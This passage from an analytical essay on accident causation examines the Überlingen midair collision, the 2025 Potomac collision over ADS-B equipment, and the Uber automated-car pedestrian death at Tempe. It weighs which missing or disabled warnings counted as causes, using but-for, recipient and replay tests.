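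Other changes limit the harm when a vessel overflows, whether or not an operator notices an alarm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that the American Petroleum Institute, which writes standards for the industry, now bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. Since 2014, it has also required safer alternatives to open stacks where escaping vapour could explode.

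## A degraded ground alert and a working cockpit alert (Überlingen, 2002)

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Part of the ground collision alert was out of service. The alerts in both cockpits worked, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite. This conflict between two protections distinguishes the accident from those described so far, in which the silent alarm and the working protections would all have called for the same response. The main account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU.

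### Two protections against a collision

Germany had delegated the airspace to Switzerland, so a controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His radar system included a short-term conflict alert. A visual warning normally appeared on the screen about two minutes before two aircraft came too close, and an audible one sounded once they were within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. Neither warning gave instructions for resolving the conflict, so the controller had to work out an instruction and radio it to a crew.

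Both aircraft also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which uses signals from other aircraft's transponders and needs no equipment on the ground. At cruising altitude, it alerts the crew to another aircraft about 48 seconds before their closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it commands a climb or descent, though it withholds these commands near the ground. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so one commands a climb and the other a descent.

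TCAS had better information than the controller. It recalculated the time to the closest approach every second, while his radar picture updated every 12 seconds. His screen did not show which commands TCAS had issued.

### The last minutes

Technicians in Zurich were changing the boundaries of the upper airspace that night. They put the radar display into a fallback mode, which removed the visual alert, and switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. This was a common-cause failure, because one planned job disabled several protections. The company's risk manager did not know about the work, so could not assess it. The audible alert kept working because its loudspeaker had a separate connection to the main computer.

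The BFU says in one passage that the controller did not know he had lost the visual alert, and in another that he remembered this only later. A backup telephone system also failed. The BFU attributes that failure to a technical defect, whereas the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes it to incorrect programming.

The controller was working alone because his colleague on the night shift had gone to rest, as was customary when traffic was light. He then had to guide a delayed Airbus to Friedrichshafen airport from an adjacent workstation, on another radio frequency. He tried seven times to call the airport on the faulty backup phone system.

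| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13 | Technicians switch the workstation to fallback mode, and the visual alert is lost |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines go out of service |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew first calls Zurich, at 36,000 feet; the Boeing reached the same height 21 seconds earlier, 64 nautical miles away |
| 21:33:24 | An alert at the Karlsruhe control centre in Germany warns of the conflict |
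| 21:33:36 | Karlsruhe makes the first of eleven unsuccessful attempts to telephone Zurich |
| 21:34:37 | The direct lines work again, but nobody tells the controller |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | He finishes speaking; TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
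| 21:35:00 | The audible alert sounds once in Zurich, and nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller began to speak seven seconds before TCAS issued its commands, so he did not knowingly contradict it. He then saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's descent became visible on his radar only eight seconds before the collision.

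*Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) reconstructed the timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller, which is useful because none of them had all the information. For example, the Boeing's captain could hear the controller's instruction to the Tupolev, but his own TCAS command came during the last second of that instruction and probably took his full attention.

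### Why the Tupolev's crew followed the controller

The Tupolev's captain was an instructor, and another pilot was flying the aircraft. The BFU suggests three possible reasons for the captain's decision. He may have had great confidence in controllers, doubted that he was allowed to disobey one to follow TCAS, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite command. None of the crew had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

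The written guidance was also confusing. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command, but it described looking out for other aircraft and following the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an "additional instrument". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which the BFU thought could imply that the controller had priority.

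The main protection should not override a backup just because the backup comes into use later. TCAS issues a command only when other measures have failed to keep the aircraft safely apart. A crew that stops to check the command with the controller may use up the time needed to carry it out.

Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, offered another explanation, that the Tupolev's crew may have thought there was a third aircraft that TCAS was not displaying. At about 21:35:12, the controller said that the other aircraft was at the Tupolev's two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but the Boeing was ahead and to the left. In *Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02*, Ladkin (2002) argued that TCAS cannot resolve some conflicts between three aircraft, and that the crew's decision to act against international recommendations may have been rational.

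*Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, a page from Ladkin's RVS research group, says the final report confirmed this conjecture. The BFU's analysis gives it weaker support, saying that the mistake added to the crew's confusion and that the captain searched to the right in vain, but not listing a third aircraft among the possible reasons for his decision. The mistake also came about 13 seconds after he had rejected the command to climb, so it cannot explain his original choice, though it may have helped keep him from changing his mind.

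### What the BFU counted as causes

The BFU listed two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late to maintain the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS command.

It also listed systemic causes. TCAS was poorly integrated into aviation because its rules and procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Swiss company had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation throughout the night, and for years it had tolerated one controller working while the other rested.

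These lists include neither the missing visual alert nor the telephone failures, though the BFU discussed both in its analysis. It wrote that the telephone problems distracted the controller, and that the visual alert would have given him ample time to keep the aircraft apart. But it reasoned that air traffic control has to work even without such an alert, and it judged the fallback mode sufficient for safe operations.

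The NTSB reasoned similarly about the take-off warning at Detroit. But the BFU calls TCAS an additional safety system too, and still counted the crew's failure to follow it as an immediate cause. The crew received a command and acted against it, whereas the controller received no visual alert. That difference may affect how an investigator judges their conduct, but it does not make the missing alert less important to the outcome. The missing alert would clearly qualify as a contributing factor under the international definition, because a working alert would have made the collision less likely.

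### Changing one thing at a time

A working visual alert would very probably have prevented the collision. According to the BFU, it would have appeared on both of the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. For a normal descent to keep the aircraft properly separated, he had to give the instruction by 21:33:49, about 47 seconds after the alert would have appeared. He might have missed the alert while he was busy with the telephone, but he acted immediately when he did notice the conflict.

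The audible alert would probably have made no difference even if the controller had heard it. It sounded after his first instruction, so he would only have learned from it that the situation was urgent. His next radar update showed the Boeing just 100 feet below its assigned height, which was within the normal tolerance. The BFU thought it unlikely that he could have worked out a safe new instruction in the time left.

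Working telephones would probably have prevented the collision too, but this is less certain. With the direct lines in service, the controller could have called Friedrichshafen without repeated attempts, leaving him more time to watch the other two aircraft. Karlsruhe could also have warned him as early as 21:33:36, more than a minute before he gave his instruction.

It is unclear whether he would have answered. He answered none of the four calls that reached Zurich on the direct lines in the last 48 seconds, but he was then dealing with the conflict or the Airbus and did not know the lines were back in service. Repairing only the backup system would have reduced the distraction but would not have let Karlsruhe's calls through, because the backup could not take calls from the direct lines.

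Karlsruhe's staff saw the danger and tried to act, but they were not responsible for either aircraft. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. The BFU considered it very unlikely that a broadcast would have prevented the collision, partly because neither crew was known to be listening on that frequency.

If the controller had said nothing, the aircraft would very probably have missed each other. The Tupolev's crew would have received only the command to climb. Even if they had ignored it and stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below them. The main doubt comes from a Russian rule that when two aircraft were on a collision course at the same height, a pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left should descend. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. But the rule did not apply in German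 airspace, where the crew was flying, and they would have had to follow it instead of a direct command to climb.

Of the possible changes, both crews obeying TCAS is the one most certain to have prevented the collision. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, analysed the accident with three simulations, from which the BFU concluded that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had accurately followed the first TCAS commands. The Boeing's crew did follow theirs, so the only change needed was for the Tupolev to climb.

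### Why-Because Analysis

The missing visual alert was a cause under the but-for test, but the official list of causes omits it. Why-Because Analysis, a method Ladkin developed, can reveal such omissions. The analyst lists the facts of an accident, draws an arrow from each fact to whatever it helped to cause, and removes any arrow that fails the but-for test. The analyst also checks whether the facts leading to each event are together sufficient to explain it.

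A simplified version for Überlingen can start from the collision and work backwards:

1. The aircraft collided because both descended on converging paths.
2. The Boeing descended because TCAS commanded it to and the crew obeyed.
3. The Tupolev descended because the controller told the crew to and the captain put his instruction above the TCAS command.
4. The instruction conflicted with TCAS because the controller noticed the danger so late.
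5. He noticed late because the visual alert was off, the Airbus and the telephones occupied him, and no other controller was watching.

The missing alert is four arrows away from the collision. It was not enough by itself to make the controller late, since he could have spotted the conflict on the radar if he had been watching, so the fifth step needs several facts. The unheard audible alert does not belong in this chain because it sounded after the late instruction.

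Testing each causal link separately can make a long chain look stronger than it is, as with the poorly maintained tank alarm. This problem does not arise for the visual alert, because restoring it would very probably have prevented the collision itself.

RVS lists two Why-Because Analyses of the accident, which differ somewhat. Jörn Stuphorn and Jan Sanders based theirs on the final report. Christina Junge presented hers three months before that report came out, using information from professional contacts. An analyst can use the method to test whether one fact led to another, but not to correct wrong facts or supply missing ones.

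Investigators can also use it to check an official finding against the evidence behind it. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer examined the probable cause given for a 1979 DC-10 accident at Chicago. They found that it left out something in the body of the report, and that the omission affected public discussion of the accident. The BFU's list of causes has a similar gap, because it does not mention that a visual alert was missing.

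### When two protections conflict

The controller's instruction came late, but the BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either the instruction or TCAS alone would therefore probably have been enough.

| Controller tells the Tupolev to descend | TCAS issues commands | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stays level | Stays level | Probable collision |
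| Yes | No | Descends | Stays level | No collision |
| No | Yes | Climbs | Descends | No collision |
| Yes | Yes | Descends | Descends | Collision |

The last row shows that the correct operation of TCAS passes the but-for test, just as the controller's instruction does. Without the TCAS commands, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it. But removing TCAS would be a poor fix, because it would leave aircraft unprotected whenever a controller failed to notice a conflict. A clear rule that crews follow TCAS when a controller's instruction contradicts it would be better. The BFU considered this the only procedure compatible with the system's design.

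An earlier ground alert could also have prevented the disagreement between TCAS and the controller, even if the controller had responded too late to maintain the required separation. TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, and the system avoids making aircraft cross altitudes. In the first 14 seconds of its actual descent, the Tupolev lost roughly 250 feet. If the controller had given the same instruction 15 seconds earlier, the Tupolev would have been well below the Boeing when TCAS acted. TCAS would then probably have commanded the Tupolev to keep descending and the Boeing to climb, in agreement with the controller.

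TCAS could reverse its commands if a crew did the opposite, but one condition was that the aircraft differed in height by more than 100 feet in the new direction. These aircraft descended at almost the same height, so TCAS did not reverse its commands. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. Eurocontrol found that the modified system would have issued a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

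That finding supports Ladkin's view that the design of TCAS needed attention as well as the crew's response to it. His *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* called for much closer scrutiny of some TCAS features. According to Ladkin (2012), in *Aerial Collision Avoidance*, Peter Brooker, a former chief scientist at the British air traffic company NATS, thought Ladkin's recommendation to verify the TCAS algorithms was not "wise". But a clear rule about whom to obey would not have helped once the Tupolev's captain had made the wrong choice, whereas a reversal could still have moved the Boeing out of the way.

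## A helicopter that was not broadcasting its position (Washington, 2025)

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter died. The helicopter carried equipment that should have broadcast its position to other aircraft but was sending nothing. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) does not list the missing broadcast as a cause or a contributing factor, because neither the controller nor the airliner's crew would have learned anything more from a working one.

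### How aircraft report their positions

An ordinary transponder is a radio that replies when a ground radar or another aircraft's TCAS interrogates it. In Mode A it replies with a four-digit code, and in Mode C it adds the altitude. In Mode S it also sends other data, including an address unique to that aircraft. TCAS uses the replies to work out the other aircraft's distance, direction and altitude.

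Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second, without needing an interrogation signal. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft and usually shows them on a cockpit display. Since 2020, the FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, with exceptions that include some military flights. It has never required ADS-B In.

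Pilots with ADS-B In can also see some aircraft that are not broadcasting their position. If an aircraft has a Mode C or Mode S transponder and is within radar coverage, ground stations can send its radar position to nearby ADS-B In receivers.

The helicopter's Mode S transponder was working, so the tower's radar could track it and the airliner's TCAS could detect it. The tower also had a conflict alert, which sounded a tone and flashed "CA" beside any two aircraft that seemed likely to come too close.

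### The last two minutes

The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published helicopter route while an instructor tested its pilot on flying with night-vision goggles. The airliner was arriving from Wichita. The controller had asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and the approach to runway 33 passed close to the helicopter route. The controller was handling the two aircraft on separate frequencies, so each crew could hear him but not the other crew.

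About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, then 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor replied that he had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", meaning the crew would keep clear of it by eye. The airliner was one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified it.

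The tower's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and at about the same time TCAS announced "Traffic, Traffic" in the airliner's cockpit. The controller then told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner. During this instruction, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The airliner's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

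### Why the helicopter was silent

The NTSB found the helicopter's transponder set to "on", but improper settings dating from its installation had prevented it from broadcasting. FAA data showed no ADS-B signal from the helicopter in the previous two years. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, attributes the missing broadcast to security concerns. Those concerns explain why the Army was allowed to fly without ADS-B Out, but not why this helicopter's transponder failed to broadcast. The brigade's procedures told crews on sensitive missions to use older transponder modes instead, and they counted training flights to mission sites, including this one, as sensitive.

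With correct settings, the helicopter would probably have been broadcasting before the collision. ADS-B Out on this transponder works only while Mode S is on, and the helicopter began replying in Mode S around when it joined the river route, about nine minutes before impact. So the installation fault seems to have prevented the broadcast, although the security policy would have permitted flying without it.

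The working transponder may have made the fault harder to notice. Receivers on the ground can locate an aircraft by comparing when its Mode S signals reach them, and public ADS-B databases include these calculated positions. Anyone who looked up the helicopter there would have found part of its track, even though it had sent no ADS-B data.

The transponder had also intermittently sent an incorrect aircraft address since at least October 2023. This defect probably made no difference to the accident either, because the tower's display still identified the helicopter and the airliner's TCAS still detected it. A wrong address could be more serious when two aircraft with TCAS have to coordinate their manoeuvres, but the helicopter had no TCAS.

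### Who would have received the broadcast?

A missing signal can be a cause only if someone would have received it, learned something useful from it and been able to act in time. The result of this recipient test depends on who would have received the signal.

| Possible recipient | Could they have received the broadcast? | What would it have added? |
|---|---|---|
| The tower | Yes | Little or nothing, because radar already showed the helicopter and the conflict alert sounded |
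| The airliner's crew | No, because the aircraft had no ADS-B In | Nothing |
| The helicopter's crew | Not relevant, because they needed the airliner's position | Nothing; the airliner was already broadcasting |
| Another aircraft with ADS-B In | Yes | A direct position instead of one relayed from radar |

The entry for the tower holds even though ADS-B locates aircraft more precisely than radar does. The controller already had a precise position. The conflict alert had identified the right two aircraft, and he asked the helicopter crew about the airliner within seconds. The broadcast would presumably have carried the same altitude, because the same transponder would have sent it. The NTSB concluded that ADS-B Out would not have improved the information the controller received.

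The controller's difficulty was judging how serious the alert was. The system detected conflicts in three ways but presented all alerts identically, so a controller had to look at the display to decide how serious each one was. Alerts were common at this airport, and controllers said they often sounded for aircraft that were already diverging. Investigators counted five separate alerts in the 18 minutes of radar recordings before the collision. A more precise position might have made the alert slightly more accurate, but it would not have shown the controller that this alert was more serious than the others.

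The airliner is a more complicated case, because it lacked ADS-B In and the helicopter lacked a working ADS-B Out. At first sight this is a double omission, like the bad brakes and the driver who did not press the pedal. But the relay from radar provided another route for the helicopter's position to reach a cockpit display:

Helicopter on display = ADS-B In AND (ADS-B Out OR radar relay)

On the night of the accident, the relay was available, but the airliner had no ADS-B In, so repairing the helicopter's ADS-B Out would have changed nothing on the airliner's display. With ADS-B In, the airliner would have displayed the helicopter whether or not the helicopter was broadcasting. The missing broadcast was therefore not a cause of the blank display, even jointly with the lack of ADS-B In.

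That conclusion is less certain for a spoken warning than for a display. One ADS-B application announces where nearby traffic is, but it relies entirely on ADS-B information, without checking it against transponder replies. If the application had needed the helicopter's own broadcast, or if the relayed position had been too poor to trigger a warning, both pieces of equipment would have been necessary, and this would have been a double omission.

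The recipient test also applies to signals that someone did send. The tower's recording contains the instruction to pass behind the airliner, but the helicopter's recording shows that the crew did not receive it. An investigator who listened only to the tower's recording might wrongly conclude that the controller's last safeguard had worked. In an earlier transmission, the crew did not receive the word "circling", which described the airliner's approach to the other runway. The NTSB thought poor reception had reinforced the crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was not a threat.

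### Simulated warnings

Investigators can sometimes run a replay test, in which they feed the recorded movements of two aircraft into a warning system that was absent or inactive and see when it would have sounded. This tests detection well because the aircraft would have followed the same paths until a new warning changed someone's behaviour. It does not show what the crew would have done after the warning.

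The NTSB gives times for two warnings that did not reach anyone, which can be compared with the two that did.

| Warning | Time before the collision | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic application on the helicopter crew's tablets | 48 seconds | It could have issued an alert, but the crew would not have heard it |
| ACAS Xa, a newer system, on the airliner | About 28 seconds | The crew would have received a traffic advisory |
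| Conflict alert in the tower | 26 seconds | It sounded, and the controller questioned the helicopter crew |
| TCAS on the airliner | About 20 seconds | It sounded, and the crew did not discuss it |

The earliest warning would have come from the helicopter pilots' tablets, but it would also have been the least useful. The pilots had the tablets strapped to their thighs, and at least one was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver. The airliner was broadcasting, so the application could have displayed it and sounded an alert. But pilots did not usually watch their tablets when flying low along the helicopter routes. They would not have heard the alert either, because their helmets could not receive the tablet's audio and the noise of the helicopter would have drowned it out. A replay test that measured only the 48 seconds of warning would overstate the protection the tablets provided.

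The airliner's crew heard a traffic advisory (TA), which reports another aircraft nearby, but received no command to climb or descend like those at Überlingen. TCAS does not issue such commands below 900 feet above the ground during a descent. The airliner was at 448 feet when the advisory sounded, and below 400 feet TCAS would have given no spoken warning. The airline's manual instructed pilots to look for the other aircraft after a traffic advisory and included the line, "Do not maneuver based on a TA alone."

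The helicopter was hard to tell apart from the city lights and hardly moved relative to them. The crew were also making a turn close to the ground in gusty wind, and TCAS did not announce where the traffic was, so they would have had to look down at a display before searching outside. When other pilots flew the approach in a simulator, one said that the advisory took all his attention. Another was high on the approach by the time he began looking for traffic, and he decided to abandon the landing. His decision suggests that even a bare advisory might sometimes separate two aircraft by chance, but it is weak evidence about the real crew. The simulator pilots had calmer conditions, and at least one had learned enough about the accident to know where to look.

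ACAS Xa is a successor to TCAS that combines transponder replies with ADS-B broadcasts. According to the NTSB, it would have given the airliner's crew about eight seconds of warning on top of the 20 they had, but they would still have had to find the helicopter by eye before acting. The NTSB therefore also simulated allowing ACAS Xa to issue commands at lower altitudes. With that change, the system would have instructed the crew to avoid the helicopter, and the risk of a collision would have fallen by more than 90 per cent.

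This is much stronger counterfactual evidence than a warning time. If the collision was otherwise almost certain, the figure means the command would have had roughly a nine in ten chance of preventing it, well above the ATSB's 66 per cent threshold. The result presumably assumes that pilots follow the command promptly, which is reasonable for trained airline crews, although the Tupolev's captain did not follow the one he received.

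Replaying one accident also does not show how often a system would give false alarms. A system that warns 48 seconds before this collision might also warn several times on every ordinary approach, and pilots would learn to discount it, as controllers had reason to discount the conflict alert. To estimate how people would respond, investigators also need to replay uneventful flights. In general FAA safety studies, ACAS Xa issued 65 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS, which is some reassurance, but those studies do not show how often ACAS Xa would issue alerts at lower altitudes near this airport.

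TCAS withholds commands near the ground to avoid false alarms. When engineers set the altitude limits, aircraft waiting on the runway were triggering commands in aircraft about to land. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these false alarms easier to avoid, but nobody had lowered the limits.

### What the NTSB counted as causes

The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed it, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system had also relied too heavily on pilots to keep aircraft apart by eye. The NTSB named three other causes: the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the overloaded tower team's loss of situational awareness, and the Army's failure to make sure pilots understood altimeter errors,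 which led this crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude.

The list of contributing factors includes the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft. It also includes the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations, such as one for ADS-B In, which the NTSB has recommended since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

This ranking reverses what "contributing" seemed to mean after the Dallas crash, where the failures of managers and regulators contributed and the warning that did not sound on the runway was part of the cause. At Washington, the regulator's decisions are causes, and the alerting limits that mattered in the last half-minute are contributing factors. Perhaps this is because the route created the danger and the alerts were only meant to warn of it. Another possible explanation is that TCAS worked as designed,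 and the crew received no command because of a built-in limit rather than a failed component.

Whether the missing equipment was a cause also depends on whose conduct the investigator imagines changing. The airline could not have fitted ADS-B In to this aircraft, because no certified product was approved for its type, and no ACAS Xa hardware was available for it either. If the FAA had required ADS-B In years earlier, manufacturers would have had a reason to develop the equipment. It therefore makes more sense to list the FAA's inaction as a contributing factor than to blame the airline for the missing equipment.

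### Recommendations about a defect that was not a cause

The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report, including several about the equipment that had made no difference to the accident. It asked the Army to inspect transponders and ADS-B equipment regularly. It asked the military's aviation policy board to check settings and aircraft addresses, and to use ADS-B Out as much as possible in busy airspace. It also recommended requiring ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever the FAA requires ADS-B Out.

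The recipient test helps to explain these recommendations, because the next aircraft to meet a helicopter that is not broadcasting may be equipped to receive such broadcasts. American Airlines, whose subsidiary was operating the airliner, had already fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 of its Airbus A321s. The recommended rule requiring ADS-B In would add many more recipients, so a fault that was irrelevant in January 2025 would become more important.

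The relay from radar also has gaps, because radar needs a line of sight and cannot operate everywhere that ADS-B ground stations can. In an area without radar coverage, a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position could be missing from both the controller's screen and an ADS-B display. In a fault tree, "no broadcast" and "no radar position" therefore belong to the same minimal cut set, even though radar was working in this case.

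The ATSB would probably have classified the broadcast fault as an "other factor that increased risk". The fault may have been more widespread, since the NTSB investigated an ADS-B Out anomaly affecting helicopters in the same battalion.

The objection is that recommendations compete for money and attention. People who read that investigators want the Army to repair its transponders may reasonably assume that a faulty transponder caused the crash. The accident also supports some recommendations more than others. It strongly supports allowing collision-avoidance commands at lower altitudes, because a simulation of this collision showed a large benefit. It revealed the broadcast fault but not how much harm repairing it would prevent. Estimating that would require data on how many military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position and how often they come near aircraft with ADS-B In.

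### The ALERT Act and the ROTOR Act

Two bills in Congress proposed different ways to carry out the recommendations. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The act would have required ADS-B In directly, according to AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week*. The House considered it in February 2026 under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. The vote was 264 to 133, one vote short, according to Keen's *U.S. House Rejects ROTOR Act after Pentagon Withdraws Support*.

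The House bill, the ALERT Act, covered more subjects, including controller training, helicopter routes and newer collision-avoidance systems. But it left much of the detail to FAA rules and performance standards, with a deadline at the end of 2031 for many aircraft. The NTSB objected to an early version, but after the House amended the bill in March, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it addressed the board's recommendations. The Air Line Pilots Association still withheld its support because the bill did not require a full ADS-B In system on commercial aircraft, and AIN's *Safety Bill Takes Step Forward in House with ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) reported that Senate leaders objected too. The House passed the bill in April by 396 to 10, according to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act*.

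The disagreement was partly about portable equipment. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* says that the amended bill let some aircraft comply with a portable receiver and a tablet. The pilots' union wanted the equipment built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts. The helicopter's tablets support the union's argument, because a portable system could have detected the airliner 48 seconds before the collision without the crew hearing an alert. The same equipment might work well in a light aircraft whose pilot can hear the tablet through a headset. Requiring an audible alert would address the problem more directly than specifying where to mount the screen.

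The military exemption was harder to resolve. Under the March version, helicopters on training missions around Washington would have to broadcast their positions unless they had a waiver or were on a sensitive mission. The Army had counted the accident flight as sensitive even though its purpose was to test a pilot. If the Army could keep using its own definition, a flight like the one that prompted the rule might still be exempt.

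The Army's own investigation, released in October, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", as quoted in Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). On 17 November, House and Senate leaders announced an agreement in principle on the civil provisions. Walsh's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026) reports that aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In. But Senator Maria Cantwell said there was no deal on the military provisions, and AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* noted that the lawmakers did not yet have a text.

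The military provisions were still unfinished in early December, when the Army postponed its plan to resume helicopter training near the airport that month. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that the Army was aiming for January and the FAA would carry out a safety review once it received a formal request.

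## Automatic braking and inattentive drivers at Tempe and Key Largo

A driver who supervises an automated car is supposed to be its strongest protection, because a person can recognise almost any danger and take over. Automatic emergency braking is a backup in case the driver doesn't react. Like the automatic shutdown at Buncefield, it works without anyone having to respond. Both protections failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. Each time, the driver was paying attention to a phone, the car did not brake itself in time, and a pedestrian died.

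### Six seconds at Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying an experimental automated driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the system with one operator, who sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The table also shows when the Volvo's own safety systems would have acted, according to a simulation by the manufacturer.

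| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system reclassifies her as a bicycle |
| 2.5 | The system predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane; *in the simulation, Volvo's collision warning sounds* |
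| 1.5 | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.4 | *In the simulation, Volvo's automatic braking starts* |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

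The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's system detected the pedestrian early but did not correctly predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers.

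In an emergency, Uber's system relied on the operator. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g. If preventing a collision required harder braking, the system first withheld braking for one second, so that a false alarm would not cause violent braking and the operator could take over. It gave the operator no signal that this second had begun. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision afterwards, the system applied it. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

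That second was valuable. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact, so it needed to brake at about 0.85 g to stop in time. The police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Full braking might just have stopped it, but only if the brakes had reached full force at once, which real brakes cannot do. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its own maximum, which was longer than the time left before impact.

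### What Volvo's braking would have done

The car's standard equipment included a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded Volvo's system and Uber's as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

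Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, changing her walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. With no response from the operator, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

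The 17 successes do not mean that the braking had an 85 per cent chance of preventing the collision. Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible movements, but nobody established that they were equally likely. The model also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car's speed was near the system's limit, since Volvo's pedestrian braking worked at up to 43 mph and the car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began.

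Physical tests give some reason to trust the sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle across a test track. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had found that another Volvo with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded from these tests that the standard equipment might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

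The case for calling the disabled braking a contributing factor is stronger than "might" suggests. The ATSB's test counts factors that affect how severe an accident is as well as whether it happens, so cutting the impact speed from 39 mph to less than 10 would be enough. All 20 simulations therefore support the same classification, even though three ended in a collision. The effect of the collision warning is less certain because the operator would have had to look up, understand the danger and brake. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while she was looking down.

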